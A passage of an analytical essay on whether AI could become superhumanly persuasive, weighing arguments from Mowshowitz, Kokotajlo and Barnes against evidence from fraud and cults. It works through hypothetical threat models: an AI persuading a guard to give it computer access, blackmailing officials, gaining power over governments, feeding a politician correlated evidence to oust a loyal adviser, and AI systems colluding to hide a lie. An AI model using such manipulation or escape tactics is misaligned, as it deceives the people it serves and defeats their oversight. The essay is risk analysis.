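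Some of the disagreement is about whether threats and bribes count as persuasion. In the discussion of *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, one participant concludes that the most effective way to persuade people is to bribe or blackmail them, and that AI will become vastly superhuman at this because it can discover their secrets and fears. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Three AI Pills* believed for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense, until a friend pointed out that the word also covered blackmail, bribery and deception. Blackmail is usually coercion, which works by making the consequences of refusal worse. An AI that could blackmail a minister would be dangerous, but we would learn little from its success about how far it could have persuaded him without blackmail.

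### An AI with every persuader's skills

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), says he can't understand why anyone would expect advanced AI to remain relatively unpersuasive. It would have the skills of many human persuaders, think much faster than they do, and take in far more information, including a target's every small reaction.

One LessWrong commenter argues that most people are susceptible to some salesman, politician or cult leader, even though any one of these persuaders may fail with most people. A system that combined all their abilities could therefore persuade most people. This argument supports a high ceiling on the share of people who would give in, which is the sense of "ceiling" that the evidence from fraud leaves most uncertain.

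The argument's strength depends on how much the persuaders' successes overlap. Suppose 100 persuaders can each get 1 percent of people to do something costly. If each succeeds with a different 1 percent, an AI with all their skills could persuade everyone. If they all succeed with the same people, it could persuade only 1 percent. If their successes are unrelated, it could persuade 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

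The clustering of frauds on the same victims hints at a large overlap, although swindlers' choice of targets explains some of it.

The AI would also have to work out which persuader a person is susceptible to, preferably before a wrong guess made them suspicious. Personal data has hardly improved persuasion in short political conversations, though an AI would learn much more about someone over months of contact.

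A persuader's success depends partly on things other than skill. A man may see a doctor because his sister begs him to, but a stranger who used the same words and tone of voice would fail. Rasputin's influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife depended heavily on their belief that he could heal their son's haemophilia, and he would presumably have had less influence if the boy had been healthy.

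Historical accounts also focus on the persuaders who succeeded. If 10,000 equally skilled agitators each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over a country, about one would succeed, and he would look like a genius. People who believe in exceptional political talent reply that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. That shows ambition and persistence, but plenty of failed revolutionaries wrote down their plans too.

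Researchers have measured persuaders directly in typed conversations about policy, and found that the humans differed little in how persuasive they were. This is evidence against the idea that great persuaders have rare skills that an AI could collect, but it is weak because no debater had the months of contact that a cult leader has with his followers.

Mowshowitz responds to the objection that context matters more than skill. He argues that context doesn't override everything else even for human persuaders, and that a capable AI could create the context it needed. He adds that an AI that needed a human presence could get one, at worst by telling someone what to say through an earpiece.

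He is at least partly right. Scam compounds create relationships from nothing within weeks, and Jean Booth's relationship with Donnie felt real enough that she got a tattoo. But swindlers do this with people who keep answering. Nobody has shown that a persuader can do it with someone who has enough friends and doesn't reply to strangers.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Believers in a high ceiling argue that it would be a strange coincidence if the best human persuaders had already reached the limit. Someone in ancient Athens could have made a similar mistake by assuming that nothing gets much colder than the worst winter he had known. Mowshowitz likewise complains that people confuse having a limit with being close to it. This is a good reason not to treat the best human as the ceiling, but it doesn't establish how much higher the ceiling is, and for some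 requests the difference could be small.

### When one success is enough

Mowshowitz also objects to sceptics who would call an AI's persuasion superhuman only if it could persuade everybody at the first attempt, using only text. An AI might need to persuade just one engineer to give it access to a computer, or one official to sign an order.

Suppose an AI needs to persuade only one person and has a 1 percent chance with each person it approaches. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so it has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

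Swindlers also rely on making many attempts, and when someone deletes a scam message, they can move on to the next person. But an engineer who refuses a suspicious request might report it, which could end the whole effort.

Suppose each failure has a 10 percent chance of exposing the effort, and exposure ends it. Each attempt then has a 1 percent chance of success and a 9.9 percent chance of exposure (0.99 × 0.1). Otherwise the AI tries again. If it can keep trying until one or the other happens, its chance of eventual success is

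0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) = 0.092

or about 9 percent. More generally, if *p* is the chance of success at each attempt and *q* is the chance that a failure exposes the effort, the chance of eventual success is *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*]. The table gives the chance of at least one success when the AI can make up to 100 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | No risk of exposure | 1% risk per failure | 10% risk per failure |
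|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 44% | 9% |
| 2% | 87% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | over 99% | 92% | 53% |

An AI can make up for a lack of skill with persistence if failure is safe, but it has to be skilled if failure is risky. If each failure carries a 10 percent risk of exposure, the AI needs about a 9 percent chance of success per attempt to have even odds of succeeding before it is exposed, and more targets would hardly help.

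The real risk of exposure is unknown and surely varies. It is probably low for ordinary fraud, since few victims report it to the authorities, and people who ignore a scam have even less reason to. Someone whose job is to guard a powerful AI system would presumably be much quicker to report a strange request. But the AI could begin with small, innocent-looking requests and drop anyone who seemed wary, as swindlers do. Many of its failures would then look like ordinary conversations.

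The calculation also assumes 100 different targets, any one of whom would do. A hundred attempts on one particular person would also have a 63 percent chance of succeeding if he had a 1 percent chance of giving in each time, however often he had already refused. But if 1 percent of people always give in and the rest never do, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen person would have only a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Repeated attempts on one person help only if his resistance varies, for example because he sometimes has a bad month.

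A specific person who has been warned is even harder to persuade, and a failed attempt may itself serve as the warning. An organisation can make persuasion less likely to succeed by requiring two people to approve anything dangerous. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of giving in, both will give in one time in 10,000.

Large projects need many more people to agree. Mowshowitz discusses Adrien Ecoffet's question of whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years, for less than $50 billion, with existing construction technology. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said no. Mowshowitz said yes, if the AI were persuasive enough, but that it would also end up taking over at least the government of California.

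An AI that can find one guard among a hundred whom it can persuade might still be far from able to get a railway built. If the railway needed the consent of 200 officials, judges and landowners, and the AI had an independent 99 percent chance with each, it would win them all over only 13 percent of the time. It could avoid some refusals by getting officials replaced, which may be why Mowshowitz expects it to end up controlling the government.

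Some people in these debates think an AI would need to be only slightly better than human persuaders to gain a great deal of power. It could be likeable enough for a handful of talented people to become attached to it, then help them work together and advance their careers. It could back many ambitious people at once, put more effort into those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis. The leaders of AI companies would be attractive targets, because they already expect good things from AI and control products that a huge number of people use. Dictators have taken over countries with only human abilities, so gaining that kind of power doesn't require hypnosis.

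The first steps of this story are believable, given how attached some users already are to chatbots, but the later ones are much less certain. Rivals would try to stop the AI's chosen people, as they try to stop every ambitious politician, and the few dictators who succeeded are a poor basis for estimating their chances.

Small advantages can still compound. Daniel Kokotajlo points out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* that a tool that helped someone's ideas spread 10 percent better would be a big deal. If the tool led each recipient of an idea to pass on 10 percent more copies, the 20th round of sharing would produce nearly seven times as many copies as it would have without the tool (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). The advantage would shrink if competing ideas had the same help.

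The argument that one success is enough requires only that a few people be very susceptible, and fraud shows that such people exist. The argument for slight superiority requires even less, since it doesn't depend on a high ceiling in any of the four senses. Neither argument gives much reason to think that an AI could persuade most people, or one particular person who was on guard.

### Learning from millions of conversations

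An AI could get far more practice at persuasion than a human can. Kokotajlo suspects that many strategies of persuasion are like complicated engines, which don't work at all until someone has refined them. A human never has enough time or data to refine them for each kind of target, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

He imagines a system that has learned how a certain group reacts to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. It gets them to reject the idea, challenges them to justify their prejudice against conscious machines, and changes the subject once they are flustered. A week later, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with a tenth of people normally. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates the kind of indirect, delayed method that a human salesman would be unlikely to discover.

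In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes estimates the cost of such practice. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for five million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute chats followed by questions about their opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used about 56,000 conversations to train the model that picked the most persuasive replies, so Barnes's budget would pay for more than 500 times as many.

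This argument mainly supports a higher average effect, because a system that learns from many people learns what works on people like them. It would have much less to learn from when trying to persuade a head of government, since few conversations with comparable people exist.

More practice might bring diminishing returns. In the LessWrong comments, one person argues that a language model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training data, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount. Another replies that the established law is a power law for prediction error, in which each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the avoidable error. Neither law is about persuasion, but under both, each equal improvement takes more data than the last.

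The results in *The Levers* give a rough idea of what Barnes's budget might achieve. If every tenfold increase in the number of conversations added as much persuasive effect as the original 56,000 did, 30 million would add about 6 points for openly available models and less than 2 for commercial ones. Effects of this size would be useful in an election, but they wouldn't give a chatbot the kind of influence a cult leader has over followers.

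But the estimate assumes a smooth curve, and Kokotajlo argues that some strategies suddenly start to work once someone has refined them enough. Logarithmic returns don't impose a ceiling either. Each further gain requires more computing power, but computing power has been getting cheaper.

Another LessWrong commenter says AI has made no progress towards superpersuasion since about late 2024, because developers have no scalable way to measure how persuasive a reply was and so can't train for it. Others in the thread disagree. Barnes also sees a problem with measurement, since what people say straight after a conversation may not match what they believe or how they later act.

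A seller or swindler can see exactly which conversations brought in money, whereas a lasting change of political opinion is hard to measure. AI might therefore improve faster at getting people to pay than at changing their convictions. If so, average shifts in opinion would be a poor guide to its progress in fraud.

Long frauds give slower feedback than quick sales. Donnie's 237 days with Booth were long enough for about 34,000 consecutive ten-minute chats. An AI could run thousands of long relationships at once, but it would still have to wait months to learn how they ended.

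Barnes thinks the main limit on persuasion is how much personal attention a persuader can give. She expects friends and partners to have much more influence than advertisements or canvassers, and AI could supply such attention very cheaply. Her "companion bot" would be an AI that a person had an even chance of bonding with emotionally within months. It would then influence that person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner does.

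AI would end the shortage of persuaders' time, but listeners' time would still be limited. Someone with three free hours a day has about 1,100 a year, and an AI would have to compete for them with family, friends and other companies' AI systems. But an AI that got most of those hours could have a large influence without superhuman skill.

Barnes also gives an evolutionary reason for doubting that persuasion can improve much. Our ancestors probably gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so she doesn't expect people to have many easily exploited weaknesses, especially in a short conversation with someone they have no reason to trust. This argument doesn't apply to mathematics, which our ancestors had no need to resist.

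People's evolved resistance to manipulation makes it unlikely that a simple trick would work on everyone. It is much weaker evidence that they could resist a persuader unlike any our ancestors met, such as one that can fake a video, impersonate a bank or keep up thousands of friendships. Similarly, the speed that gazelles evolved to escape cheetahs doesn't protect them from rifles. People also evolved the ability to trust one another, because they couldn't cooperate without it, and a swindler who earns their trust overcomes much of their resistance.

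Neither author was certain that AI would become dramatically more persuasive. Kokotajlo, writing when GPT-3 was new, expected defences to improve as well and doubted that the tools would get massively better. Barnes estimated the chance that an extra $100 million of effort could produce each of three kinds of system at least a year before AI was capable of long-term strategic planning. Her estimate was 30 percent for the companion and 30 percent for an assistant that people would consult for advice and allow to filter their news.

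She gave a 15 percent chance to a much more powerful persuader. People would know in advance that they were talking to an AI that could fake videos and might be trying to manipulate them. They could talk to it for as long as they liked, and about half would then trust it more than any other source of information, at least for the next few days.

That last system would come closest to showing that the ceiling is high even for people who are on guard. Barnes called her numbers "very made-up", and they are partly forecasts of timing, so a low figure could mean that such a persuader is impossible, or only that AI will become capable of strategic planning first. The assistant scenario seems much less speculative now that hundreds of millions of people use an AI assistant every week.

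### False facts and new goals

Barnes treats the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what AI could achieve. Kokotajlo similarly notes that phoning someone under a false identity and asking for a secret is surprisingly effective, and he imagines software that could carry out this fraud almost as well as a person, at very little cost and on any scale. If a swindler with a few stolen photographs can exploit people, it seems to follow that something far more intelligent could get them to do almost anything.

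But deceiving people is different from changing their goals. A person's decision depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she wants it. Suppose a fraud victim is told that a £5,000 fee will release £200,000 from a trading platform. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the platform is honest, paying looks worth £175,000 on average (0.9 × £200,000 − £5,000). If she thought the chance was 1 percent, paying would look like a loss of £3,000 on average. The swindler needs to change only her estimate of the probability, because she already wants the money.

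To change his victim's goals, the fraudster would have to get her to pay even though she knew that the platform was fake and that he would keep everything. A good test is therefore whether people keep paying after they learn the truth, since someone who was only deceived should stop.

Investment fraud mostly looks like deception by this test, since the FBI's warnings seem to have stopped many victims from paying more. Romance fraud is harder to classify. Booth had presumably wanted love before she met Donnie, but she hadn't wanted to look after him in particular. She later sent money to a second man, who had admitted to being a scammer. She may have believed his latest story, or come to value his company enough to pay for it.

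Cults are probably better evidence that persuasion can give people new goals, because some members give up careers and families for purposes they didn't have before. But much of the research on cults consists of interviews without a comparison group, and people who join may already have been looking for a cause. Barnes suspects that it is hard to make someone believe one chosen falsehood with the conviction of a delusion. She thinks it may be easier to manipulate whom they trust, which could be part of how cults work. If so, an AI could direct much of what a follower did without changing his deepest values.

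An AI may not need to change anyone's goals to do enormous harm. Caplan's ten words couldn't make him want to die, but the lie "Your daughter is in hospital after an accident. Come now" would get almost any parent to leave work at once, because parents love their children. People with strong and predictable goals are in some ways easier to deceive, since a swindler knows what they will do if they believe him.

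*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI could turn a politician against a longtime adviser. The AI tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once ignored the AI about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot. A think tank's report shows that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were consistently misguided, and angry emails from voters demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest it can find.

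Much of this evidence comes from the same AI, but the politician doesn't know that. Suppose he starts by thinking there is a 1 percent chance that his adviser is disloyal, then sees six pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the pieces were independent, they would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, raising the chance of disloyalty to about 88 percent. If they all repeat a single claim, they should multiply the odds only by 3, raising the chance to about 3 percent. He could reason perfectly well and still dismiss a loyal adviser because he didn't know where his evidence came from.

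Ordinary fraud is evidence that the ceiling on AI persuasion is high for the most susceptible people. The case of the trusted AI extends this to a specific, fairly sensible person, provided he isn't on guard against the AI itself, and it requires much less persuasive skill than hypnosis would. In *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, an online exchange about such cases, one participant argues that the AI's power would come mainly from its record of useful advice and its control over what people see.

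Another objection in the exchange is that politicians have always depended on technical advisers, some untrustworthy, and democracies have survived. The reply is that an AI might combine the roles of personal assistant and extremely competent adviser, with more reach than any human in either role. Human advisers also tend to have rivals who gladly point out their mistakes, but if every office used the same AI, the rivals' objections might come from that AI too.

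Other AI systems could check a persuasive AI's claims, but the essay on misaligned AIs warns that they might collude with it or never be able to notice the lie. Checking also takes time, and the essay predicts that officials who distrust a very capable AI will fall behind those who rely on it. Officials wouldn't have to check everything, though. A politician could accept his AI's advice on most matters and still find out for himself where the evidence came from before dismissing someone who might have contradicted it.
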